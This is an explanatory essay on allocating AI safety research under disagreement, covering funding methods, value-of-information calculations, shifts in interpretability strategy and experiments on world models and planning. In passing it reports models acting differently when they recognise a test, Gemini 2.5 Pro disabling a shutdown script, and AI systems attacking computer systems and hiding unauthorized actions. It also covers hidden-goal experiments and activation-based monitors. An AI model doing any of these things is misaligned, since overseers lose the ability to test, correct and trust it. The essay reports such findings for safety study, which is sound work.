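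Parts of the plan have since changed. In its 2023 post, Anthropic promised to commit publicly to developing more capable models only if they met safety standards. It published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy later that year, but the policy has since become less firm about pauses. Its interpretability team has also moved from trying to explain whole networks towards work that should be useful sooner. Anthropic had said that its allocation of resources would "rapidly adjust" as it learned more about its scenario. But it gave no budget shares or rule for changing them, so outsiders can't tell how far the changes were a response to evidence about the scenarios.

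### Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

Coefficient Giving, a foundation called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is the largest funder of AI safety research. Its technical safety team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, according to *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page from the research training programme MATS.

In February of that year the team invited proposals in 21 research areas and expected to spend about $40 million on them. Some areas, such as experiments on models that falsely appear to share their developers' aims, suit people who worry about hidden goals. Others, such as finding inputs that bypass a model's safety training, would be useful to almost anyone. Several concern interpretability, and one is for entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence.

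The foundation also practises what it calls **worldview diversification**. It puts substantial money behind each of several outlooks it finds plausible, instead of giving everything to the one that looks best. One of its reasons is diminishing returns, as in the example of the 100 researchers. But its worldviews mostly differ over which causes matter, for instance whether to help poor people now or reduce the risk of a future catastrophe. This hedges the foundation's overall spending, because its malaria grants will still have saved lives if the sceptics are right about AI, but it doesn't divide the AI money between people who disagree about how models work.

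The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a more formal method, which it calls the **S-process**. The fund distributes money mostly from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, and gave about $35 million in 2025. The process has roughly five steps.

1. The funders choose several "recommenders", who read the applications.
2. For each applicant, every recommender draws a curve showing how valuable another dollar would be, given how much the applicant has already received. The curve usually falls as the amount rises.
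3. A computer program simulates the spending. It gives out each recommender's share in small amounts, and each amount goes to the applicant that the recommender values most at that point, taking the others' grants into account.
4. The recommenders compare results, discuss them and revise their curves.
5. The funders draw similar curves for the recommenders themselves, which determine how much money each one directs, and then make the final decisions.

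The curves build diminishing returns into the procedure. The S-process also avoids averaging opinions. If one recommender out of six thinks a project is outstanding and the other five think it is worthless, the project would have a low average score, but its one supporter can still fund it. The fund deliberately designed it this way, and it gives a minority view of how models work a much better chance of getting money. The drawback is that one enthusiast may also be able to fund something the other five consider harmful, unless the discussion or the funders stop it.

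### Shared assumptions

Twenty-one research areas may amount to fewer than 21 separate bets, because some could fail under the same conditions. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) illustrates this with ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If they all fail under exactly the same conditions, the chance is 10%, the same as with a single technique.

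Dung and Mai compared seven techniques with seven general ways a technique might fail. One is a "safety tax", where a method makes a model so much worse or more expensive that developers won't use it. Another is a sudden jump in what AI can do, which might defeat methods that worked until then. They tentatively conclude that the techniques share many weaknesses, though with noticeable variation. They ran no experiments, so this is an informed judgement about future conditions.

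A funder should sometimes prefer a less reliable technique because its failures overlap less with those of existing safeguards. Suppose an existing safeguard fails 10% of the time. A second technique also fails 10% of the time, but it fails in 80% of the cases where the first does, so both fail 8% of the time. A third technique fails 40% of the time, but for unrelated reasons, so it and the first both fail only 4% of the time.

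The example of the 100 researchers has the same problem, because it assumed that one of the two programmes must be right. Suppose there is a 20% chance that both rest on the same false assumption, such as that people can recognise a correct answer. The 57/43 split then has a 57% chance of success, down from 72%. If a third programme would be right in exactly those cases, the funder should move 22 people to it, which raises the overall chance to about 64%.

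Most of Coefficient Giving's 21 areas share the assumption that dangerous AI will be built much like today's language models, so experiments on current models are informative. That may well be true, and it is hard to experiment on anything else. The areas also reflect one team's judgement. MATS says that writing a section of such a call usually involves a long literature review and consulting many outside experts. This broadens the range of ideas, but the team still decides whom to consult.

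The donors overlap too. By rough public estimates, Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million to AI safety of all kinds in 2025, more than six times as much as the next largest funder. Lightcone Commons, a fund announced in 2026, uses the S-process and has initial funding from both Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient Giving's main donors. Such a fund usefully brings in different recommenders, but a researcher whose ideas put off two or three wealthy people may still have few places to apply.

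### Where the effort goes

*Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* (2025) is one of the few attempts to list the whole field. Its compilers say they are not specialists in most of the work and spent only about two hours on each entry. They give many research agendas a "target case", which is roughly how difficult a situation the work is meant for. Excluding the labs' own entries and the large section on evaluations, the review lists 62 agendas: 21 for the average case, 16 for a pessimistic case, 14 for the worst case and 11 with no label.

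Staff are divided less evenly than that portfolio suggests. Shallow Review estimates that over 100 people work on safeguards such as classifiers and monitors, an average-case agenda. Six of the 14 worst-case agendas have ten people or fewer. Reverse-engineering networks is the main exception, with 100 to 200 people. Small teams may be right for theoretical work that few people can do, but they may also mean that some views get only a token share.

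Research agendas are also spread unevenly across problems. Shallow Review's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) counts 24 agendas that address the difficulty of specifying human values, but only six that address the tendency of a goal-directed system to resist being switched off or changed. Someone who worries about AI systems having lasting goals would probably want more than six agendas on the second problem.

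Coefficient Giving seems to spread its money widely. It is listed, under its current or former name, beside at least 18 of the 62 agendas, including some for each target case. But the list doesn't show how much each agenda receives, because the compilers do not collect public funding figures. A foundation could give 95% of its money to average-case work and still appear in every category. To show that it was hedging, it would have to publish what it spends on each scenario and the share it had intended to spend.

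### Rules for moving the money

A portfolio also needs a way to change, or it will keep funding a view after that view has been discredited. Manski gives an example of a rule that adjusts the allocation automatically. A school district is considering a summer programme to prepare pupils for high school. Under the existing curriculum, pupils complete an average of 2.7 of the four years of high school. Nobody knows the average for the new programme, which could be anything from 0 to 4, so the regret formula assigns (4 − 2.7)/4 = 32.5% of pupils to it.

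After a year, 90% of the first group have completed a grade, so their final average must be between 0.9 and 3.9. The same formula now gives the programme 40% of the next group. As further results arrive, the share rises to 50%, then 70%, then 100% once the district knows that the programme's average is 3.1. The district chose the formula before it saw any results, so nobody has to argue about each step.

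A funder could do something similar with its 100 researchers. It might announce that a particular experimental result would raise its confidence in the first programme from 60% to 75%, because the result is twice as likely if that programme is right as if the second is. If that result occurred, the best split would change from 57/43 to 69/31. Only 12 people would have to move, which matters because researchers take time to retrain and grants often last for years.

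Anthropic's 2023 plan had no such rule. Coefficient Giving can change its priorities with each new call, and the S-process starts afresh in every round, so both can respond to evidence. But neither the 2025 call nor the S-process specifies in advance which finding would move money from one view of AI to another. The funders' opinions can therefore change without evidence, or stay the same despite it.

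Writing a rule for when to move money between the views would be easier than choosing which results should trigger it. Anthropic warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist, so funders can't use good behaviour in tests as the trigger.

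## Paying to settle the question first

A funder that divides its researchers among rival views still needs evidence about which view to back. It could first pay for research on whether models have dangerous lasting goals, and put off large commitments until the results are in. A lab could do the same before it releases a model. Decision analysts can estimate what such research is worth before anyone pays for it, and the estimate depends heavily on how reliable the research is.

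### Evidence-based AI policy

The investor Martin Casado stated the view in the title of an essay that Casper and colleagues cite, "Base AI policy on evidence, not existential angst". He wants governments to wait until they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of existing technologies such as search engines.

Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 19 colleagues, including Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote "AI as Normal Technology", made a more careful case in 2025. They want policymakers to base AI policy on scientific evidence and to use policy to produce that evidence faster. Some harms, such as scams and privacy violations, are well documented. For others, including a loss of human control over AI, the evidence is partial and experts' predictions differ widely. Bommasani and colleagues think policymakers should respond to such disagreement by looking for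 ways to get better evidence sooner.

In the meantime, they want governments to adopt measures that produce evidence. They accept that early action may prove useless and that waiting may leave people unprotected, and they point out that fossil fuel companies misled the public about climate change while the companies' internal reports anticipated severe harm. Under the proposed measures, developers would test models before release with the help of outsiders, who would disclose who paid them and how much time and access they had. Governments would collect reports of harm from AI systems in use. The law would also protect independent researchers acting in good faith. At present, someone who bypasses a model's safeguards to measure how easily criminals could misuse it usually breaks the developer's terms of service, and may lose access or face legal action.

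Much of this overlaps with the process rules that Casper and colleagues favour, so the two groups disagree less about what to do now than their papers' titles suggest. But most of these measures would provide more evidence about how models behave and how people use them than about whether a model has lasting goals.

Bommasani and colleagues also note that fields differ over what counts as evidence. Health policy relies on randomised trials and observational data, while economic policy also accepts theoretical forecasts, and AI policy has no settled standard. They recommend "if-then" plans, as Mengesha does, because people who disagree about when the evidence will arrive can still agree on what to do once it does. A lab can use the same idea to decide whether a study is worth paying for, by listing the possible results and what it would do in response to each.

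### What a perfect answer is worth

The **value of perfect information** is how much the expected loss would fall if the lab could learn the truth before choosing:

value of perfect information = lowest expected loss without the answer − expected loss with it.

With a weighted average probability of 30.5% that the model has dangerous goals, the lab's best option without an answer is "layered safeguards", with an expected loss of 19.15. If the lab knew that the model was harmless, it would choose "tests only" and lose nothing. If it knew that the model had dangerous goals, it would choose "hold back" and lose 25. The expected loss with a perfect answer is therefore 0.305 × 25, or about 7.6, so the answer is worth 19.15 − 7.6, or about 11.5 units.

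No study of this question can be worth more than that. In an MIT lecture, Richard de Neufville teaches the value of perfect information as an upper bound on what a study is worth. The lab can therefore reject a study that costs 15 units without asking how accurate it is. De Neufville also covers the exact value of imperfect information, but doubts that calculating it is very valuable in practice. The calculation matters a good deal for disputes about how models work, though, because nobody is offering a perfect answer.

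### What an imperfect study is worth

The **value of imperfect information** accounts for the chance that a study is wrong. For each possible result, the lab works out how likely that result is, how it would revise its probability, and which option it would then choose. It multiplies the expected loss of that option by the chance of the result, adds up these products, and subtracts the total from 19.15.

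Suppose a study gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not the model is dangerous. It will report dangerous goals with probability 0.305 × 0.8 + 0.695 × 0.2 = 0.383. In 0.244 of that 0.383 the model really is dangerous, so after this result the lab's probability rises to 0.244/0.383, or 64%. That is above 50%, and the lab holds the model back. After the opposite result, the probability falls to about 10%. That is below 14%, so the lab releases the model on tests alone. The expected loss is then

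0.383 × 25 + 0.617 × 9.9 ≈ 15.7,

where 9.9 is the expected loss from "tests only" after a reassuring result. The study is therefore worth about 3.5, less than a third of the value of a perfect answer.

| Chance that the study is right | Probability of dangerous goals after a reassuring result | Probability after an alarming result | Value of the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 23% | 40% | 0 |
| 70% | 16% | 51% | less than 0.1 |
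| 80% | 10% | 64% | 3.5 |
| 90% | 5% | 80% | 7.5 |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 11.5 |

A study that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing to this lab, because neither result would change what the lab does. The study would move the lab's probability to 23% or to 40%, and "layered safeguards" is the best option at both.

Several weak studies can be useful together. If three studies of this quality made their mistakes independently and all found dangerous goals, the lab's probability that the model has such goals would rise to about 60%. If all three were reassuring, it would fall to about 11%. Either result would change the lab's choice. But three teams that use the same method on the same model will probably make some of the same mistakes.

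### The camps disagree about the research too

The sceptics put the chance of dangerous goals at 1%. Their expected loss is 1 without an answer and 0.01 × 25 = 0.25 with a perfect one, so a perfect answer is worth only 0.75 to them. Without an answer, the worried experts would hold the model back and lose 25. With a perfect one, their expected loss would be 0.6 × 25 = 15, so the answer is worth 10 to them. A research budget of 5 units is therefore worthwhile to the worried experts but not to the sceptics, even though both groups want to know the truth and have calculated correctly.

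The 80% study is worth 3 to the worried experts and nothing to the sceptics. An alarming result would raise the sceptics' probability from 1% to only about 4%, because most alarms are false when the starting probability is so low, and 4% is not enough to change what they do. A study with equal error rates in both directions would have to be right more than 94% of the time for an alarming result to change that.

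A study that rarely raises false alarms would convince the sceptics more easily. Suppose it still detected 80% of dangerous models but wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless ones. An alarming result would then raise the sceptics' probability that the model is dangerous to about 45%, enough for them to add safeguards, and the study would be worth about 0.4 to them. Researchers who want to persuade sceptics should probably work harder on avoiding false alarms than on catching every dangerous model.

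Being confident of danger reduces the value of an answer just as being confident of safety does. If the worried experts were 95% sure instead of 60%, a perfect answer would be worth only 1.25 units to them. The most an answer can be worth in this example is 12.5 units, to someone who thinks the chances are even. Research therefore appeals mainly to people who haven't made up their minds, and a funder shouldn't expect much enthusiasm from people who are confident either way.

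### The cost of waiting

So far we have assumed that the answer arrives immediately. In practice a lab has to wait for it, and needs one of the other rules to decide what to do with the model in the meantime.

Suppose the figures in the table cover a year of use, and the losses build up evenly. If the lab releases the model with layered safeguards while a study runs for six months, the answer can reduce only the second half of the year's losses. A perfect answer is then worth about 5.8 instead of 11.5, and the 80% study about 1.7 instead of 3.5. If the study takes a year, neither is worth anything for that model.

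At 30.5%, six months of "hold back" during the study has an expected loss 2.9 units higher than six months of "layered safeguards". A perfect answer would still leave the lab 2.8 units better off overall, but the 80% study would leave it 1.2 units worse off than releasing the model with safeguards and doing no research. Both results are before subtracting the cost of the research. Holding the model back becomes the better choice if a dangerous model could do most of its harm in the first few weeks, because safeguards during the study would then give little protection.

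Delay matters less if the answer applies to later models. Suppose ten similar models were either all harmless or all dangerous. A perfect answer before the first release would be worth about 115 units, and one that arrived a year late, after the first model but before the other nine, would still be worth about 104. Economists have used similar reasoning to value better knowledge of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, since many later decisions depend on it.

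Foundations and governments have a reason to pay for research that could settle the question, because a lab counts only the benefit to its own models, while its competitors can read the published result for free. But the next generation of models may work differently, in which case the result would be only indirect evidence about them.

### "Conditional Trees"

Research can be useful only if it asks a question whose answer would change people's minds. Between 2022 and 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find such questions about AI, with funding from Coefficient Giving. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the method and a test of it.

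In interviews of about an hour, the researchers asked 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters (people with exceptional records of accurate forecasting) for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then asked which events before then would change that probability significantly, and by how much. Each event had to have at least a 10% chance of happening. The answers form a "conditional tree", a chain of possible events with the risk re-estimated at each one. Anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions would receive $1,000.

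Interviewees usually described events too loosely for anyone to say later whether they had happened, so a team of writers turned the descriptions into 75 precise questions. For example, "power-seeking behaviour" became a question about whether an AI system would do things such as infiltrating key systems or manipulating people, and developers would then have to try to disable or destroy it at a cost of more than $5 million.

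Eight superforecasters then estimated each event's probability and how their probability of extinction would change if it did or did not happen. The researchers scored each question by how much its answer would change a forecaster's belief on average. A question about an event that would change beliefs a lot but almost certainly won't happen therefore gets a low score. The researchers also expressed each score as a percentage of the maximum, which is roughly the share of a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction that the answer would remove.

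For comparison, they took the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two popular websites. Nine of the 13 interview-based questions in the comparison scored higher than all ten. Among questions due to be resolved by 2030, the interview-based ones were nine times as informative on average, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). Among questions with dates between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

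The ninefold result shows that asking experts what would change their minds works better than collecting popular questions, at least for these eight people. Popular questions are a rather weak comparison, since people on forecasting sites often choose questions that interest them, not ones that give clues to something else. The forecasters spent no more than a minute on each question and had to judge very small probabilities decades ahead. They were also predicting how they would change their minds, and nobody can check those predictions until it's known whether the events happened.

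Even the best questions removed little of the uncertainty. The top one removed 6.3%, the next 3.6%, and the best question from the websites 0.3%. The top question was about AI causing large-scale deaths and an ineffective response to them. The second was about events such as AI systems freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year. If a lab waited for evidence like this before acting, the harm it wanted to prevent would already have happened.

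The two groups also seemed to find different questions informative. The experts, most of whom were very worried about AI, favoured questions about advanced capabilities and successful alignment, while the more sceptical superforecasters preferred questions about concrete harm. McCaslin and colleagues call this weak evidence because the samples were small. If the difference is real, a result that changes one group's views may not change the other's.

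Their score also differs from the value of information in the worked example, because it measures how far beliefs move, not how much a decision improves. The study that is right 60% of the time would score above zero on their measure but is worth nothing to the lab. A funder could start with a list of questions made this way, then keep only those whose answers would lead someone to act differently.

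### Google DeepMind changes course

Funding interpretability research looks like the most direct way to answer the question about models' goals. The most ambitious work in mechanistic interpretability aims to reverse-engineer a whole network until researchers can explain what every part does. If it worked, it would give labs and funders close to perfect information. Two of the leading teams have now moved away from that aim.

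Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post from December 2025, explains why the company's mechanistic interpretability team had changed direction over the previous year. Newer models showed behaviour that bears directly on safety, such as recognising that they were being tested, so researchers could study it in real systems. The team had also been disappointed by the progress of ambitious reverse-engineering, both its own and other people's.

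The post lists several obstacles. A network may use the same neurons for many unrelated concepts, which is called superposition. When researchers disable one component to see what it does, others may compensate and hide the effect. Agents are even harder to study, because their behaviour emerges over many steps and depends on the tools they use.

The team spent much of 2024 working on sparse autoencoders, secondary networks trained to re-express a model's tangled internal activity as a small number of meaningful features. It judged its progress largely by how accurately the features reproduced the original activity. Accuracy improved, but the team didn't know how much accuracy it needed or what a given improvement would let anyone do. It learned more when it tested the method on practical tasks, where simpler methods often did better. Sparse autoencoders were still useful for discovering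 things that nobody had thought to look for.

Google DeepMind now starts from a problem that matters for safety and picks a "proxy task", a test on today's models that shows whether a method helps. In one such task, one group of researchers trains a model to have a hidden goal and another tries to find out what it is. The team tries the simplest methods first. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down, the researchers read its written reasoning, suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it, and confirmed this by rewording the instructions, without needing to look inside the network.

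Partial knowledge can also change a decision. Anthropic's alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 found no misbehaviour, but the model misbehaved about 8% of the time when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test. The researchers still had a very incomplete picture of how the model worked, but this result was the information a lab needed to decide how far to trust its behavioural tests.

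The team calls full reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and says more time and investment might make it work. Its leader, Neel Nanda, sounds more pessimistic in an interview with Rob Wiblin. Wiblin's introduction says Nanda considers the most ambitious vision "probably dead" and sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AIs are thinking.

Some researchers think the change is a mistake. One reader, replying to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, argued that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's work, and that demanding results within ten years drives people away from such discoveries. The team accepts that this might be true and that part of the field should follow its curiosity, but it thinks too many researchers already do. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that the new approach keeps methods that beat a benchmark, whether or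 not they help anyone understand the model. These objections seem stronger for funders than for labs, because a lab needs help with its next model, while a foundation can afford to support a few people whose work may take twenty years.

### Anthropic does the same

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on December 3, 2026. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team had long tried to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how they work together. It now gives more weight to research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

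Lindsey's reasons are largely about urgency. Models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who read only the written reasoning and the final output may miss more of what goes wrong. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorized actions. Investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" at the time, and its internal activity may be the best record of that.

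The team still does basic research, including work on how training shapes a model's later behaviour, but it now also describes models at coarser levels than individual components. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents one tool for doing this. One copy of a language model describes internal activity in ordinary words, and another copy tries to reconstruct the activity from the description. Anthropic used the tool before it released Claude Opus 4.6, and found cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test but did not mention this in its output.

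A description can allow a good reconstruction and still be partly wrong, and the "trap" essay warns that the tool may describe thoughts the model never had. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings by other methods. Lindsey says that Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the primary line of defence.

### Waiting for a full explanation

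Anyone who plans to wait for a complete account of how models work must consider that two of the teams best placed to produce one now have other priorities, and neither has set a date for it. A lab deciding whether to release a model should value interpretability as it would any imperfect study, by asking how often the method is wrong and which results would change its plans.

Both teams' work is also increasingly useful as a safeguard, whether or not it settles the question. Suppose a monitor based on a model's internal activity raised the share of harm that "layered safeguards" prevent from 70% to 80%. The loss with a dangerous model would fall from 40 to 30, so at a 30.5% chance that the model is dangerous, the lab's expected loss would fall by about 3 units. That is nearly as much as the 80% study is worth, and the lab would not have to wait to find out whether the model has goals. The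 sceptics would gain nothing from either the monitor or the study, because they would release the model on tests alone either way.

The pessimism about full explanations may be premature. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition, and that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. He calls this argument a working hypothesis. One of his main examples is an early image-recognition network whose last layer seemed to contain almost no interpretable neurons. He finds that after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, at least 99% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI has discussed buying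 Goodfire or partnering with it, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

If Cammarata is right, a full explanation would cost much less than either team assumed, and funders would have good reason to pay for more of this work. But labeling every neuron would not be enough to show whether a model has lasting goals. Researchers would still have to work out how millions of neurons act together over a long task, and the two camps would have to agree on what counts as a goal.

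## Can research settle these questions? The record on world models and planning

The five approaches disagree about whether research can settle the disputes about language models in time, and whether settling them would change what a lab or funder does. The experiments so far on world models and planning give some idea of how quickly research can settle such disputes.

Researchers have run experiments on world models in game-playing networks since 2022 and on internal planning in a growing number of language models since 2025. They have answered several narrow questions, some within months, but still disagree about whether language models "have world models" or "plan".

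### Othello-GPT

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Players flip a line of their opponent's discs by trapping it between two of their own. In work first published in 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on written lists of moves. They did not give it the rules or any depiction of the board. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square except the four that are filled at the start. It learned to continue a game with a legal move almost every time.

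Whether a move is legal depends on where the discs are, so the model might have worked out their positions. Or it might have learned many rules of thumb about which moves follow which. To find out, the researchers used **probing**, which means reading information from a model's internal activity. A probe is a small separate network that receives the numbers inside the model partway through a game. It learns from many examples to guess one fact, such as whether a certain square is black, white or empty.

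The team trained 64 probes, one for each square. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that the probes were wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with 26.2% on a copy of the model with random weights. The comparison is necessary because a probe can learn part of the task by itself, even from a model that has learned nothing.

The model might not use the information a probe can read, so the researchers also tried **intervention**, changing a model's internal activity to see what follows. They kept the list of moves the same but changed the numbers inside the model that represented a disc. The model's predictions shifted towards moves that would be legal on the altered board. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) treats these results as the standard evidence that such networks form world models.

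In the original result, only fairly complex probes worked. Linear probes, which just weight the numbers and add them up, did little better than chance. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes also work, with errors below 10%, if they are trained to detect "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". The model represented the board from the point of view of the player about to move. A simple probe is less able to work out the board itself, so this was better evidence than the original result that the model represents it. It also showed that a probe can fail because researchers have looked for the right information in the wrong form.

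Yuan and Søgaard then repeated the experiment with seven language models, including GPT-2, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of computer-generated games, all seven chose an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. They were worse at producing two legal moves in a row, with error rates of about 3% to 6%. On a smaller set of real games, the error rates were 3% to 14% for one move and 22% to 37% for two. Models that had already been trained on ordinary text often did worse than models trained only on games.

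Because probes can pick up accidental correlations, Yuan and Søgaard also compared the models' internal activity directly. They found that a simple mathematical transformation could map one model's representation of a game onto another's, in some cases with 99% accuracy. The original result was therefore not a quirk of one network. The match is weaker evidence that the models represent the board, since seven networks that had learned the same shortcuts might also match.

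### Legal moves without the whole board

Keyon Vafa, who asked about the marble and the beach ball, thinks a world model should also help with new problems. Newton's laws are useful because they apply to tides and cannonballs as well as planets. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test based on this idea, which measures a model's **inductive bias**, its tendency to generalise from a few examples in one way rather than another.

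For Othello, the researchers gave every board position an arbitrary label, 0 or 1. They trained a model further on a small number of labelled games, then had it label others. Different lists of moves can lead to the same position, and a model that relies on the board should give those lists the same label. It should also usually treat different positions differently. Vafa and colleagues scored each tendency on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model.

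A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, was trained on 20 million games of Othello, and its preferred move was legal about 90% of the time or more. It scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer with no Othello training scored higher on both, at 0.71 and 0.84. Learning the game had therefore not made the network more likely to use the board on a new task. Four other types of network improved on the first score with training but got worse on the second.

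Vafa and colleagues also found a likely reason: the model had kept only as much of the board as it needed for the next move. When they trained it to draw the board, it often got some discs wrong, but the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one.

Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it to predict the gravitational force on each planet and looked for the formula that best fitted its predictions. They got a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's law. In three of the formulas, the force didn't depend on distance.

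Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Kepler to Newton* that much of this failure came from the format of the data. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin an unrelated starting code, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours, and it did so only roughly. Gravity depends on distance, which a network cannot work out without an accurate map.

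Liu and colleagues gave their network ordinary coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that it learned to handle its own small errors. The network then fitted ellipses to the orbits, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler had done. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it formed representations of Newtonian forces. With a long history of positions, the network can continue the curve without representing forces.

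So a transformer can learn Newtonian mechanics from orbits, and whether it does depends on details that Vafa and colleagues had no particular reason to suspect. That weakens any general claim that prediction never leads to a world model. But Liu and colleagues knew the right answer in advance and chose the format to suit it, which nobody can do for everything a language model reads about. Their explanation also concerns orbits and doesn't account for the Othello scores.

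### Several games and simulated households

A chatbot has to handle many sets of rules at once, and Chawla and colleagues tested a small version of this problem. They trained eight-layer networks on 40 million games, half from ordinary Othello and half from a variant. In one variant, a player flips only the outermost trapped discs, and in another, trapped discs disappear from the board.

The networks used much the same representation of the board for both games. When the researchers used a probe from one game to alter a disc in the other, it worked nearly as well as the matching probe. A further variant kept the ordinary rules but scrambled the names of the squares. The network's representations of the two versions looked unrelated, with a similarity of 0.03, but rotating one set to fit the other raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random data. The network had apparently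 learned one structure and encoded it in two ways. The researchers also found the part of the network that tracked which game was being played, and by changing it they could switch the rules the network applied to an ambiguous opening.

This is clearly reuse of a world model, but it differs from the reuse Vafa and colleagues tested. Chawla's networks saw 20 million examples of each game, whereas Vafa's had to apply the board to a new task after seeing a few examples.

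Research on text environments uses "world model" in another sense. In these programs, an agent types a command, such as opening a drawer, and the program describes what happens. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Word to World*, asked language models to predict the program's replies. In a simulated household, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the exact reply 65% of the time without examples and 77% of the time with three. Two much smaller open models, with seven and eight billion parameters, scored above 99% after training on 40,000 recorded sessions. They scored 77% to 79% in an online shop and about 49% in an environment where agents call software tools.

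Small errors could still add up over a long task. Li and colleagues let agents work in one model's imitation of the household program, then replayed the same actions in the real program. The agents succeeded 96% as often as when they worked in the real program from the start, compared with 67% in the shop. An accurate imitation can be useful despite such errors. When GPT-4o checked its actions against a model of the shop before taking them, its results improved by 5.5%.

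These tests measure a model's output, so they don't show how the model produces it. A model might predict the drawer's contents from a consistent representation of the room or from thousands of small regularities.

### What each side can cite

| What someone might mean by "world model" | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers can read the state of the world from the model's activity | Probing | Yes for Othello, in several kinds of network |
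| The model uses that state to choose its output | Intervention | Yes for Othello, including variants of the game |
| The model applies that state to new tasks | Inductive-bias test | Mostly no for Othello; for orbits, the original test failed |
| The model can predict what an action will lead to | Text environments | Yes in simple settings after training, less so in open-ended ones |

These results don't contradict each other. Sutskever's supporters can cite the first two rows and Vafa's the third, and both would be reporting the experiments correctly. Chawla and colleagues think part of the dispute disappears if researchers use "world model" to mean an internal representation good enough to reconstruct the state of things. Othello-GPT has a world model in that sense. It also has one if the term means a representation that the system uses to produce its outputs, though the evidence is stronger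 for how the board is arranged than for how it changes. Someone who reserves the term for a detailed simulator, at the top of Andreas's spectrum, has good reason to doubt that Othello-GPT has one.

The third row has the least evidence, but it probably matters most to labs, because they want to know whether good behaviour in tests will carry over to unfamiliar situations.

### The rhyme experiment

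In the best-known experiment on internal planning, researchers at Anthropic in 2025 gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line ended in "a starving rabbit". It might have written that line word by word and looked for a rhyme only at the end, or it might have chosen "rabbit" before it began the line.

The researchers split the model's activity into features with an auxiliary network, much like a sparse autoencoder. At the line break, before the model began the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote that the man's hunger was "a powerful habit". The words before the rhyme also changed, which suggests that the model had been writing towards it. In 25 other poems, the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended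 its line with the injected word 70% of the time.

They found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan, or their tool missed some of the plans. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) point out that the evidence came from a small number of examples and that outsiders couldn't reproduce it because the model is proprietary. The method also requires training an auxiliary network, which takes days on a high-end chip even for a model of modest size.

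### Planning or improvising

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) propose a definition of planning meant to apply to any model. Some part of the model's activity must represent a word that comes later, and suppressing that activity early must change the next word, change at least one word in between, and remove the later word from the output. If the activity affects only the later word, at the last moment, they classify the model as improvising.

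They gave the same line about the carrot to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which rhymes, but they found no sign that the model had planned the rhyme. The sounds and theme of the first line seem to have together produced "habit" at the end.

The same model did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by the second item of each pair, which is numbered 1 in this programming language. While the model was choosing a comma, its activity already represented the "1" that would come several tokens later. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model closed the bracket instead and its program failed. Of 60 tasks, they classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and couldn't classify the other 36. Some of those were ambiguous because the later word was already in the prompt,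 or because the intervention made the model write nonsense.

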